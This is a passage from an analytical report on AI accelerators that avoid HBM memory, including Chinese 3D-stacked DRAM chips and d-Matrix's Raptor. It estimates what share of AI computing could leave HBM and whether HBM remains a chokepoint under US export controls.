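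YMTC also plans to enter the DRAM market. Its third factory should reach about 50,000 wafers a month by 2027 and might later double that, with about half the output going to DRAM. YMTC also has long experience of bonding wafers, because it makes flash cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then joins them. Samsung has licensed YMTC's hybrid-bonding patents, according to Korean media.

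## Chinese accelerators that do without HBM

Wafer bonding, at which YMTC is skilled, offers another way to avoid HBM. A chip company can bond DRAM directly above or below the processor, which removes the need for HBM stacks and an interposer. In July 2026 Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up also known as DFSX, announced a data-centre accelerator of this kind, the DF1000. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) gives the company's figures of 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s of links to other chips. Because its processor is made on an old 14-nanometre process, the DF1000 has only about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 4-nanometre H100, but it has nearly twice the memory bandwidth.

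That trade suits decode, because the DF1000 does 81 operations for each byte it can read, compared with 295 for the H100, so decode would leave less of its arithmetic capacity idle. Hadidi (2026) estimates in *Should You Split Decode?* that doubling an accelerator's memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by 39% to 49%, while doubling its arithmetic speed cuts it by at most 1.8%. These estimates come from a model of the hardware, and Hadidi has worked at d-Matrix, an American company developing a similar chip.

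### Why vertical connections carry more data

HBM's data lines have to cross the processor's edges, and Rubin has 16,384 such lines. Memory above or below the processor can connect across the whole face of the die. The densest method is hybrid bonding, in which a manufacturer polishes two surfaces flat and fuses their copper pads without solder. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes pads 3 micrometres apart, or about 110,000 connections per square millimetre. If each connection carried 1 gigabit per second, half a square millimetre of connections could carry the DF1000's 6.4 TB/s.

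The bottleneck then moves from the wires to the DRAM arrays. A bank, the basic block of DRAM cells, can deliver only so much data at a time, so designers divide the die into many small banks and read them all at once. Each bank needs its own control circuits, so adding banks leaves less room for storage.

DFSX says its connections are less than a micrometre apart. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, reports the company's claim that stacking provides ten times as many vertical connections as conventional methods and five times the bandwidth at the same capacity. Raptor, d-Matrix's chip, has connections 36 micrometres apart, yet offers nearly 16 times the DF1000's bandwidth. Finer bonding alone is therefore a poor predictor of a chip's speed.

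### What is missing from the DF1000's specifications

Coverage of the launch omits the chip's memory capacity, the maker of its DRAM, and independent test results. Capacity matters most to a buyer, because a chip with high bandwidth but little memory can look better than an H200 on a specification sheet and still be much harder to use.

DFSX claims 500 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B and 20 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek-V3.2, but Mujtaba's article, which reports these figures, doesn't give the number of chips or users. With 8-bit weights, one DF1000 could read all of Llama 3 70B's weights about 91 times a second, and generating each token for a user normally takes one full read. The 500 tokens per second must therefore be a total for several users or several chips, unless the software guesses tokens ahead.

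It is also unclear whether the DF1000 is shipping yet. TrendForce reports that it was ready for mass production in July, with shipments expected by the end of 2026, while Mujtaba describes it as already shipping. The end-of-2026 date seems more credible because it comes from the company.

The DF2000, also on a 14-nanometre process, should double the arithmetic speed and reach 15 TB/s. A third chip, the DF3000, should reach 20 TB/s, slightly more than a Rubin. TrendForce gives launch dates of late 2026 for the DF2000 and late 2027 for the DF3000. But City News Service's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) quotes DFSX's founder, Wei Shaojun, as expecting the next generation only to tape out, meaning that the finished design goes to the factory, by the end of 2026. Volume production usually takes many more months, so the DF2000 looks unlikely to go on sale before the second half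 of 2027.

DFSX has money and potential customers. TrendForce reports that the company was valued at 12.3 billion yuan after a funding round in April, and that its shareholders include China's National AI Industry Investment Fund and funds linked to Meituan, Xiaomi and the ride-hailing company Didi.

### Raptor as a yardstick

d-Matrix has disclosed far more about Raptor, including in a paper with the University of British Columbia at ISCA, a peer-reviewed conference on computer architecture. Each card has 32 GB of DRAM and reads it at 100 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *d-Matrix stacks AI accelerator directly on custom DRAM* (2026). It can therefore read its whole memory more than 3,000 times a second, compared with 67 for a Rubin.

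d-Matrix measured 0.37 picojoules on working silicon for moving a bit between Raptor's DRAM and processor, and it puts the figure for HBM4 at about 2.4. The difference saves 0.22 joules on the 13.7 GB moved for each token of the reference workload, only about an eighth of the energy a Rubin and its share of the rack use per token. The saving matters more at very high speeds. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports d-Matrix's estimate that moving 100 TB/s through HBM would take 1.92 kW, compared with 296 W through Raptor's vertical connections.

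Tom's Hardware compares those 296 W with a power budget of 422 W per package, which would put data movement at 70% of the power. Hadidi lists Raptor as a two-chip card that draws an estimated 844 W. Since 100 TB/s is the figure for the whole card, data movement probably takes about a third of the card's power.

Heat is the main drawback of stacking. DRAM stores each bit as a small charge, which leaks away faster when hot. At 85°C the cells hold their data for 32 milliseconds, but at 105°C, the temperature d-Matrix designed for, they hold it for only 4 milliseconds, so the memory must refresh eight times as often. d-Matrix kept each memory bank short, at 1,366 rows, so that refreshing takes only 1.37% of the bandwidth. It also put the processor on top, against the cooling plate, with the DRAM underneath.

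Faulty banks are another problem, because d-Matrix can't replace a DRAM die after bonding it. Each die has 840 banks but needs only 768, which leaves 72 spares. If 1% of banks failed at random, fewer than one die in a thousand would work without spares, but almost all would work with them.

Raptor's design sacrifices capacity, and its memory holds 11.4 MB per square millimetre, about half as much as an HBM4 die. Chief technology officer Sudeep Bhoja blamed much of the gap on the older DRAM process the company used. HotHardware says the design can use up to four DRAM layers, but Bhoja told the Hot Chips audience that getting one layer to work was hard enough.

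d-Matrix has not named the company that makes its DRAM, and it plans to launch Raptor in 2027. Its performance figures are projections from early silicon, and nobody outside the company has tested the card.

### The reference workload on stacked memory

The DF1000 has no published memory capacity, so the table uses two guesses. The higher, 80 GB, comes from Li, Yin and colleagues, who report that their industry partners can stack four DRAM layers, for 80 GB or more. The lower, 40 GB, fits DFSX's claim of five times the bandwidth at equal capacity, if the company was comparing itself with Nvidia's H200. It is also close to what four layers as dense as Raptor's would hold on an 800-square-millimetre processor, which is near the largest size that factories can print.

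| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Units needed | Most tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 5 | 70 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 10 | 29 |
| DF1000, if 80 GB | 80 GB | 6.4 TB/s | 18 | 84 |
| DF1000, if 40 GB | 40 GB | 6.4 TB/s | 35 | 163 |
| d-Matrix Raptor | 32 GB | 100 TB/s | 43 | about 3,100 |

The DF1000 looks faster with less memory only because the buyer then needs more chips to hold the model. Even in the better case, a job that takes ten Huawei chips would take 18 from DFSX, though users would get their answers nearly three times as fast.

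The Raptor figure is unrealistic because communication between cards would limit speed long before memory did. V3 has 58 expert layers, and each needs two exchanges between cards, or 116 per token. Hadidi assumes a delay of 0.5 to 2 microseconds per hop within a group of linked cards. At the slower end, these delays alone would limit speed to about 1,800 tokens per second.

d-Matrix's own projections imply a bigger loss. It expects a rack of 72 cards to give 32 users 785 tokens per second each on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, according to HotHardware. With 4-bit weights and a million tokens of context per user, one step would read at most about 1.9 TB, which the rack could do some 3,800 times a second. The projected speed is about a fifth of that.

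Running at a fifth of the speed their memory bandwidth allows, 43 Raptors would give each user of the reference workload about 600 tokens per second. By Hadidi's estimates, they would draw the same power as 20 Rubins, whose memory bandwidth limits them to 280 tokens per second per user. Raptor would therefore be about twice as fast for the same power, if d-Matrix's projections hold and the Rubins reach that limit.

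The advantage shrinks as caches grow. With 1,000 users, V3 needs 7.7 TB of memory, which fits on 27 Rubins but takes 241 Raptors in four racks, and traffic between racks is slower than traffic within one. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would need 20 Raptors for the same number of users, so cache compression helps stacked DRAM too.

Small memory capacity matters less for pretraining, because thousands of chips share the model. About 7,800 DF1000s would match the arithmetic speed of the 4,096 H100s in the trillion-parameter example, and each would need roughly 18 GB for its share. Their 900 GB/s links are as fast as the H100's, while the GDDR workstation cards had to use PCIe. On paper, this makes the DF1000 a better training chip than those cards. City News Service quotes Wei as saying that the company's current chips focus on training, but the same article says that chips designed for training will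 come in the next generation. DFSX would still have to build software that keeps thousands of its chips working together.

### Chinese chips with LPDDR, GDDR or SRAM

Chinese companies sold accelerators with ordinary graphics and phone memory well before the US restricted HBM. Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo inference card has up to 96 GB of LPDDR4X at 408 GB/s, Cambricon's MLU370-X8 has 48 GB of LPDDR5 at 614 GB/s, and Moore Threads' MTT S4000 has 48 GB of GDDR6 at 768 GB/s.

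The reference workload would fit on 15 of the Huawei cards, 29 of the Cambricon cards or 29 of the Moore Threads cards, but each user would get at most about 4, 13 or 16 tokens per second, respectively. Such cards are adequate for smaller models or overnight work. All three have much less bandwidth than the DF1000, which is why stacking appeals to a company that can't buy HBM.

Another Shanghai company, Guangyu Xinchen, uses stacked memory in processors for smaller devices. *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's claim that its TC1000 processors have reached mass-production deployment. These are edge chips, which run models on or near the device that uses them, so they would replace little HBM even if they sold well.

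SRAM is a poor fit for China's shortage. d-Matrix's earlier product, Corsair, reads its SRAM at about 300 TB/s per pair of cards, but each pair holds only 4 GB, so the reference workload would take 344 pairs. d-Matrix estimates that an SRAM cell is about ten times as large as a DRAM cell, and SRAM takes up space on logic wafers, which Chinese chipmakers lack most. The cells are even larger on an older process.

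### Bonding tools, DRAM and logic wafers

Hybrid bonding tools are the easiest input to obtain, as US rules don't cover them, but using them well is harder. Wei concedes that stacking several layers of silicon often lowers yields. DFSX stacks whole wafers, so bad dies end up in the stacks, as in Huawei's five-wafer design. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of stacks with four DRAM layers would work.

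The DRAM has to come from China. Raptor's memory delivers 32.6 GB/s per square millimetre, 16 times the US threshold for HBM, and the DF1000's probably delivers about four times the threshold. A Korean factory would therefore need a licence to sell such dies to a Chinese chip designer. TrendForce relays a report that the DF1000's whole supply chain is domestic, which would leave few possible DRAM suppliers besides CXMT.

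Chinese factories can probably make this DRAM without the newest tools. In an earlier speech, Wei proposed pairing 14-nanometre logic with 18-nanometre DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*. A standard cell at 18 nanometres covers about 0.00194 square micrometres, just too large to count as advanced under the US rule on factory equipment. The factory could still fall under the rule if its DRAM is too dense. At Raptor's density, one layer holds 0.09 gigabits per square millimetre, below the limit of 0.288, but four layers hold 0.36.

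Stacked DRAM may also use less memory silicon than HBM for the same bandwidth. Each DF1000 has four layers of 800 square millimetres, or 3,200 square millimetres of DRAM. Eight HBM3 stacks of eight dies each would use about twice as much silicon and deliver 6.6 TB/s, almost the same bandwidth as the DF1000. They would also hold several times as much data. CXMT could therefore equip more chips per wafer with stacked DRAM than with HBM, but each chip would hold a smaller part of a model.

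That increases the need for logic wafers. If Raptor's processors cover the same area as the DRAM beneath them, the 43 cards for the reference workload need about 120,000 square millimetres of logic silicon, or roughly two wafers, compared with about a sixth of a wafer for five Rubins. Extra DRAM layers would reduce the difference but lower yield.

DFSX's wafers are easier to get than Huawei's because they use an older process, but controls still affect their supply. Since 2022, US rules have restricted equipment for factories that make advanced transistors at 14 nanometres or below. Wei describes limited access to newer processes as the domestic industry's fundamental constraint. Bonding can give a 14-nanometre chip more bandwidth, but only better transistors or more wafers will add arithmetic capacity.

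## What share of AI computing could leave HBM

Together, the alternatives to HBM cover every kind of AI work, from pretraining to running a chatbot on a phone. They differ widely in cost and in how close they are to real use.

### The alternatives side by side

The third column of the table shows whether each alternative replaces HBM or only reduces how much of it the work needs.

| Workload | Memory used instead | Effect on HBM | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
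|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving models with small caches and 4-bit weights | None, though a lookup table can sit in ordinary DRAM | Reduced, by up to 67% for DeepSeek-V3 | Small loss of quality, hard to isolate | In use at DeepSeek |
| Light use on phones, laptops and home PCs | LPDDR, GDDR | Replaced | Models at least 6 to 12 months behind the best | In use |
| Slow decode on LPDDR cards | LPDDR5X | Replaced | 11 tokens per second per user instead of 70, and about 2.5 times the energy | Qualcomm's card listed as active, Intel's due in 2027 |
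| Prefill on GDDR chips | GDDR7 | Replaced | None if the chip costs under 60% as much as a Rubin | Withdrawn by Nvidia, reportedly revived with HBM4 |
| Fast decode | SRAM | Partly replaced, since GPUs do the prefill | Over three times the cost per token in one example | First Groq racks starting up, Cerebras capacity short |
| Decode on 3D-stacked DRAM | DRAM bonded to the processor | Replaced | At least 18 DFSX chips for a job that takes five Rubins | DFSX due to ship by the end of 2026, d-Matrix in 2027 |
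| Storing paused conversations | LPDDR, DDR5, flash | Reduced | Up to about half a second to reload | In use |
| Holding weights in high-bandwidth flash | Flash | Reduced | Users wait seven times as long if one Rubin replaces five | Samples due in 2027 |
| Pretraining | GDDR, or SRAM with DRAM outside | Replaced | About twice as many GDDR cards as H100s | Done at 1/40 of Llama 3 405B's computation |

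The estimate below counts only computing that could move to other memory, because a more efficient model running on a Rubin still uses HBM. But reducing the HBM that models need may matter more for the supply of AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. The choice of model therefore makes a bigger difference than any change of memory in the table.

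### How AI computing divides

The newest company figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers and at most 7% on free access, so at least 66% went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

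Other figures give inference a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half research and development (R&D) and half inference. Epoch AI also cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D and $2.7 billion on inference that year, a split of 60% to 40%. All of these figures measure money rather than machine time, and Epoch AI warns that research tends to use chips less fully than a final training run does.

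"R&D" also covers much more than pretraining. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, most R&D spending went on something other than the final training runs of released models. Some of that other spending was on reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's R&D figure includes staff using Claude, so much of this work is ordinary decode. This partly reconciles Anthropic's accounts with Jensen Huang's claim at Nvidia's March conference that AI is "way past training" and now in inference.

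The leading laboratories don't do most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed divided by that of an H100. Its median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million at the end of 2025. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so the five had less than 47% of the total. Their capacity has been growing faster than the world's, and 50% is a reasonable guess for their share at the end of 2026.

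Very little is known about how everyone else uses their chips. Huang said in March that the five largest cloud companies made up 60% of Nvidia's business, and that some of their chips go to internal work such as recommendation systems and search (NVIDIA). Epoch AI leaves this work out of its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta.

The following split of the world's AI computing is therefore an assumption. The five laboratories use half the total, with 60% of that half going to R&D and the rest to language-model inference. Everyone else uses 15% of the world total for training, 20% for language-model inference, and 15% for recommendation, search and other models. R&D and training then make up 45% of the world total, and language-model inference makes up 40%.

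Dividing those two blocks further takes more guesswork. In this estimate, the 45% consists of 25 points for pretraining and other weight updates and 20 for generating text for research. The 40% consists of 6 points for batch jobs, 4 for fast decode, 12 for prefill and 18 for ordinary decode. Prefill is therefore a little over a third of non-batch inference. DeepSeek's share was higher in 2025, at about 42% of its GPUs, but the estimate is lower because agents reuse more stored context and so need less prefill.

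### What runs without HBM now

No one has published the share of accelerators that lack HBM. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch says account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. Its companion data on memory leave out Groq and Cerebras (Epoch AI). The sales data cover only flagship chips (Epoch AI), so they exclude servers full of graphics cards.

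OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing equipment at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI capacity at 10% to 15%. If its share of power was the same, the world had 13 to 19 GW. If we assume the total was 15 GW and doubled during 2026, we get a rough total of 30 GW at the end of 2026. The table compares that total with rough guesses for hardware without HBM.

| Hardware in service without HBM | Low | Middle | High |
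|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 50 MW | 75 MW | 100 MW |
| Groq | 0 | 25 MW | 50 MW |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 0 | 50 MW | 200 MW |
| Server cards with GDDR or LPDDR | 100 MW | 300 MW | 850 MW |
| Total | 150 MW | 450 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Share of 30 GW | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% |

The Cerebras row starts from 60 MW, which is 0.2% of 30 GW, because the company's revenue is about 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The high figure for Qualcomm assumes that HUMAIN has already installed its whole 200 MW order, which is unlikely. The last row is the least reliable. Its middle value corresponds to about 300,000 cards drawing 1 kW each, including their share of the server's power, and nobody outside the chip companies knows whether that is close.

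If two-thirds of the 450 MW arrived in 2026, hardware without HBM made up about 2% of the 15 GW added that year. Both the HBM-free capacity and the total exclude phones, laptops and home computers.

### What could move by 2030, and at any price

The next two questions concern work that now runs on HBM. The estimate multiplies each workload's share of computing by the fraction that could move off HBM, then adds the results. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate, so the calculation here is original, and the fractions are judgements based on the cases above.

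| Workload | Share of computing | Economic by 2028–2030 (low / middle / high) | Possible at any price (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and other weight updates | 25% | 0 / 2 / 10% | 10 / 60 / 95% |
| Generating text for research | 20% | 2 / 10 / 30% | 50 / 85 / 100% |
| Prefill | 12% | 5 / 20 / 50% | 80 / 95 / 100% |
| Ordinary decode | 18% | 2 / 10 / 30% | 40 / 80 / 100% |
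| Fast decode | 4% | 20 / 45 / 80% | 50 / 80 / 100% |
| Batch inference | 6% | 5 / 20 / 50% | 80 / 95 / 100% |
| Recommendation, search and other models | 15% | 5 / 15 / 40% | 50 / 85 / 100% |
| All AI computing | 100% | 3 / 12 / 32% | 44 / 79 / 99% |

In the middle case for 2028–2030, prefill contributes 2.4 percentage points to the share of AI computing that could leave HBM, recommendation and similar work 2.25, and research generation 2.0. Ordinary decode and fast decode add 1.8 each, batch inference 1.2, and pretraining 0.5.

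Pretraining gets the smallest fraction because only developers who can't buy Rubins have much reason to move it off HBM, and those in China have much less computing to move. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Prefill should be the easiest work to move off HBM, and the 20% would be higher if Nvidia had kept its GDDR chip. Nvidia accounted for more than 75% of all HBM used in AI chips by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI), so its design choices largely determine what the market does. The middle case assumes that a few rival designers sell GDDR or LPDDR prefill chips while Nvidia stays with HBM.

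The middle-case figures for decode and research generation are based on stacked DRAM working about as well as Qualcomm and d-Matrix hope, but arriving late and in small volumes. The fraction is higher for batch jobs because nobody is waiting for the answer. The 15% for recommendation models is close to a guess because the models vary so much in size.

Moving fast decode to Groq racks only partly removes the need for HBM, because the racks work alongside HBM GPUs. At 400 tokens per second, the racks replace about half the Rubin GPUs in the reference workload, and nine out of ten with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The middle case assumes that SRAM systems handle 75% of fast decode and replace 60% of the GPUs there, so 45% of fast-decode computing leaves HBM. The low case uses 40% and 50%, which gives 20%, and the high case uses 90% and 90%, which gives 81%. Prefill for these requests is counted in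 the prefill row.

Buyers have mixed reasons to leave HBM. HBM accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, so chip designers would save a lot by avoiding it. The saving can be minor for companies that serve models. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on serving its models in the first half of 2026, so hardware that cut that cost by a fifth would add only about 3 percentage points to its margin. But Anthropic also says demand exceeds its computing capacity, and a company in that position might buy a less efficient chip because it is available.

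Long contracts also slow the change. Tom's Hardware adds up Anthropic's commitments to about $800 billion, running as late as 2036. The commitments it lists are for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and AMD's Instinct chips, all of which have relied on HBM so far. Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027 but can't easily leave most of the others. Anyone who expects the high case by 2030 has to explain who would run that hardware instead.

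"Possible at any price" means only that hardware without HBM could do the work, however slowly or expensively. The low case is based roughly on what companies have shown on real machines, and the high case includes calculations that look sound on paper. The estimates consider each workload separately. Moving the middle case's 79% all at once to LPDDR5X with equal bandwidth would free about 17% of the big three's DRAM wafers but need about 73% of them, and phones, PCs and ordinary servers could not spare that many.

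### What moves the result most

Varying one fraction at a time between its low and high values shows where the middle estimate of 12% is fragile.

| Assumption varied | Range of the 2028–2030 estimate |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 11–14% |
| Fast decode | 11–13% |
| Prefill | 10–16% |
| Recommendation and other models | 10–16% |
| Research generation, ordinary decode and batch together | 8–21% |

The same chip would serve all of the last three workloads, so the estimate depends mainly on whether someone sells a chip without HBM that decodes more cheaply than a Rubin. Qualcomm's AI250 and d-Matrix's Raptor are the obvious candidates, but customers have tested neither.

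The split between workloads matters much less. If every user of AI chips resembled Anthropic in the first half of 2026, with 66% for R&D and no recommendation systems, the middle estimate would fall from 12% to 10%. The fraction for pretraining has the largest effect on the third question. Raising it from 10% to 95% raises the "any price" figure from 67% to 88%.

The choice of measure changes the 12% by more than the workload split does.

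| Measure, same middle case | Share |
|---|---|
| Power of the HBM accelerators whose work moves | 12% |
| Power of the new hardware, if it draws twice as much for the same work | 21% |
| FLOP/s | 7% |
| Tokens generated for customers | 15% |

The FLOP/s figure is lower because decode chips need little arithmetic speed. They are assumed to have 27% of the arithmetic speed of the GPUs they replace, the same as a DF1000 relative to an H100 at equal bandwidth. The token figure excludes research, prefill and recommendation. Its calculation also assumes that batch jobs produce 1.8 times as many tokens per watt as ordinary service, and fast decode 0.3 times as many.

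Memory bandwidth would be the worst measure. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from the five largest designers have shipped with a total of 68 to 75 million TB/s of HBM bandwidth, based on evidence up to the start of 2026. About 1,750 Groq racks would match that bandwidth with a tiny fraction of the memory. The choice of measure also matters among chips that all have HBM. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that over one year, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

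### How the estimate compares with other figures

Huang's 25% for Groq applied only to customers with a lot of high-value work, so it can't be compared directly with the middle estimate, which sounds half as large. A quarter of the world's language-model inference would be 10% of AI computing. If half of that inference fits his description, the share falls to 5%, or about 3% after the discount for the GPUs the Groq racks still need. The middle case has 1.8% because it assumes slightly less fast decode and leaves a quarter of it entirely on GPUs. In the same talk, Huang also split an imaginary data centre's power equally among four tiers of service, but he called that example simplistic.

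AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 6% of its computing in 2027 to run AI researchers, mostly on specialised inference chips. That is higher than in the middle case, where research generation that moves off HBM makes up about 2.7% of a laboratory's computing. The forecast assumes superintelligent researchers thinking at 50 times human speed, which would push far more of the work towards SRAM. Its "specialised" chips could also include some with HBM.

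Memory-industry analysts describe the shift but don't say how large it is. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix looks beyond HBM as inference workloads diversify*, reports that SK Hynix is planning for more than GPUs paired with HBM. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) lists five options for Nvidia's rivals now that Nvidia has Groq's technology, including partnering with Cerebras or moving to processing-in-memory. TrendForce, meanwhile, forecasts that HBM will take a growing share of DRAM wafers in 2027.

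Both can be right because AI computing is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If demand for HBM grew at that pace, it would recover from a 12% loss in less than two months.

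## Would substitution weaken HBM as a chokepoint

The middle estimate of 12% applies to buyers who are free to choose a Rubin. A buyer who cannot get HBM has to choose between the substitutes and nothing, so it will accept slow or expensive hardware that other buyers would reject. For China, the more relevant figure is therefore the 79% of AI computing that could run without HBM regardless of price.

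### Three tests

A chokepoint is a part that lets whoever controls it hold back everyone further down the supply chain. It remains a chokepoint if the work needs it, few companies supply it, and replacing it takes a long time.

HBM passes the supply test most clearly. Three companies make almost all of it, and Wang reported in December 2024 that TSMC had about 90% of the capacity for the packaging method that joins HBM to leading processors. China has CXMT and XMC, a subsidiary of the flash maker YMTC. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* identifies XMC as an HBM developer.

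It is less clear whether developers need HBM. Every leading model whose hardware is known was pretrained on chips with HBM, but GDDR cards could do the same work if a developer bought about two in place of each H100. HBM saves a great deal of money and trouble, but that does not make it indispensable.

Wang estimated that CXMT would need six to eight years to match the advanced HBM of 2024. Less than two years later, CXMT was sending customers samples of HBM3E, though with low yields and speeds. Chinese supply is still far smaller than Nvidia's, however. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable HBM will be 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a gap of about 100 times, so Huawei would make only about 1% as much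 computing as Nvidia if it relied on Chinese HBM.

### A forecast that missed Huawei's other chip

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, made the strongest case that HBM would remain a chokepoint. They calculated that the Chinese foundry SMIC could make enough processor dies for more than 5 million of Huawei's 910C accelerators in 2026, but that there would be enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. They dismissed GDDR and LPDDR as "not suitable" for leading models trained with modern reinforcement learning, or for large-scale inference. They expected that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, when it made 805,000.

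Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million in 2026.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably similar to LPDDR |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The chips with HBM total 750,000, slightly fewer than in 2025, and the number with Chinese HBM is close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. Their forecast was wrong because Huawei also made just as many chips without HBM.

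Huawei says the 950PR uses its own HBM, called HiBL. Epoch AI disagrees, citing a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. It adds that CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM when the chip entered production. The bandwidth is also consistent with LPDDR, since 1,024 data lines of the fastest LPDDR5X would deliver almost exactly the 1.4 TB/s of the card Huawei launched. Epoch AI also considers a custom design possible.

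If Epoch AI is right, this is the largest known case of substitution. A 950PR has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so 750,000 of them equal about 375,000 H100s. That is 43% of Huawei's output for the year, and it adds about 74% to what the chips with HBM provide.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, so it doesn't refute everything Patel and colleagues said about slower memory. For decode, 13 of the cards could hold the reference workload and give each user about 13 tokens per second, compared with 29 on ten 950DTs. A speed of 13 tokens per second would be usable for a chatbot but slow for an agent.

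### Freed stacks go to training

Huawei puts plentiful memory on its prefill chips and saves HBM for decode and training. This can greatly increase the number of chips available for training. Suppose, for illustration, that China has HBM for 1.6 million AI chips, about what its 2024 stockpile could supply, and that 60% of those chips do inference. That leaves 640,000 for training. Moving half the inference to chips without HBM would free another 480,000 for training, bringing the total to 1.12 million, a 75% increase.

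In general, the rise equals m × i / (1 − i), where i is the share of HBM chips doing inference and m is the share of that inference that moves.

| Share of HBM chips doing inference | 10% of inference moves | 25% moves | 50% moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| 60% | 15% | 38% | 75% |
| 80% | 40% | 100% | 200% |

Moving half of inference off HBM would go well beyond the middle case for 2028–2030, in which about 18% of language-model inference moves. If inference had been using 60% of HBM chips, reassigning the freed chips would give training 27% more. Chinese companies have more reason to move than the average buyer, so the share they move should be higher.

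The gain also depends on having spare processors. If each replacement chip has half the bandwidth of the one it replaces, the 480,000 chips' worth of inference needs 960,000 new chips. If the total number of processors were fixed, moving inference this way would leave fewer for training. But China can probably make enough processors in 2026. About 70 pairs of dies the size of the 950's fit on a wafer, so even if only 40% worked, 960,000 chips would take about 2,900 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

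*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. A run of that size would take about 29,000 H100s 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. Geopolitical Monitor estimates that Huawei's 910C has only about 40% of an H100's performance, so the same run would take about 73,000 910Cs. The original 640,000 chips could therefore handle eight such runs at once, and 1.12 million could handle fifteen, if the networks and software kept up.

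So displacement would determine how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how large their biggest run can be, but not whether China can train a model of that size. Both matter a great deal in competition with American companies, which own far more chips.

### Do the controls speed up the alternative?

Geopolitical Monitor argues that US controls delay a Chinese AI industry built on Chinese hardware but also make one inevitable, because companies that can't count on American chips have to plan for Chinese ones. Washington kept changing its rules on Nvidia's chips, and H200 sales stalled while buyers waited to learn the conditions.

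Wang's account of the memory industry supports this. Chinese memory makers neglected HBM, probably because they saw little demand for it. Because of the controls, CXMT gained customers who had almost no other supplier.

Zakaria extends the argument to other memories. The industry settled on HBM because it was the easiest route, he argues, but it no longer is for China, so Chinese companies may turn to hybrid bonding, high-bandwidth flash or computing inside memory. In late 2025 he thought they were nowhere near adoption. By July 2026 Dongfang Suanxin had announced its 3D-stacked chip, which *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (Cao, 2026) describes as a way round the restrictions. That month, *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reported that CXMT was turning to custom 3D DRAM after losing access to HBM tools.

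But China wanted its own memory industry long before December 2024. Geopolitical Monitor itself traces the goal to the Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, and says Chinese authorities invested an estimated 220 billion yuan to scale up CXMT. The controls probably changed the order of Beijing's priorities more than the goal. The substitute that has reached large volume, the 950PR, uses rather ordinary memory, and the stacked designs are still unproven.

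### What the substitutes still need

Those who expect the chokepoint to hold reply that a chip without HBM still needs DRAM, bonding tools and processor wafers, which China is also short of, but these shortages differ a lot.

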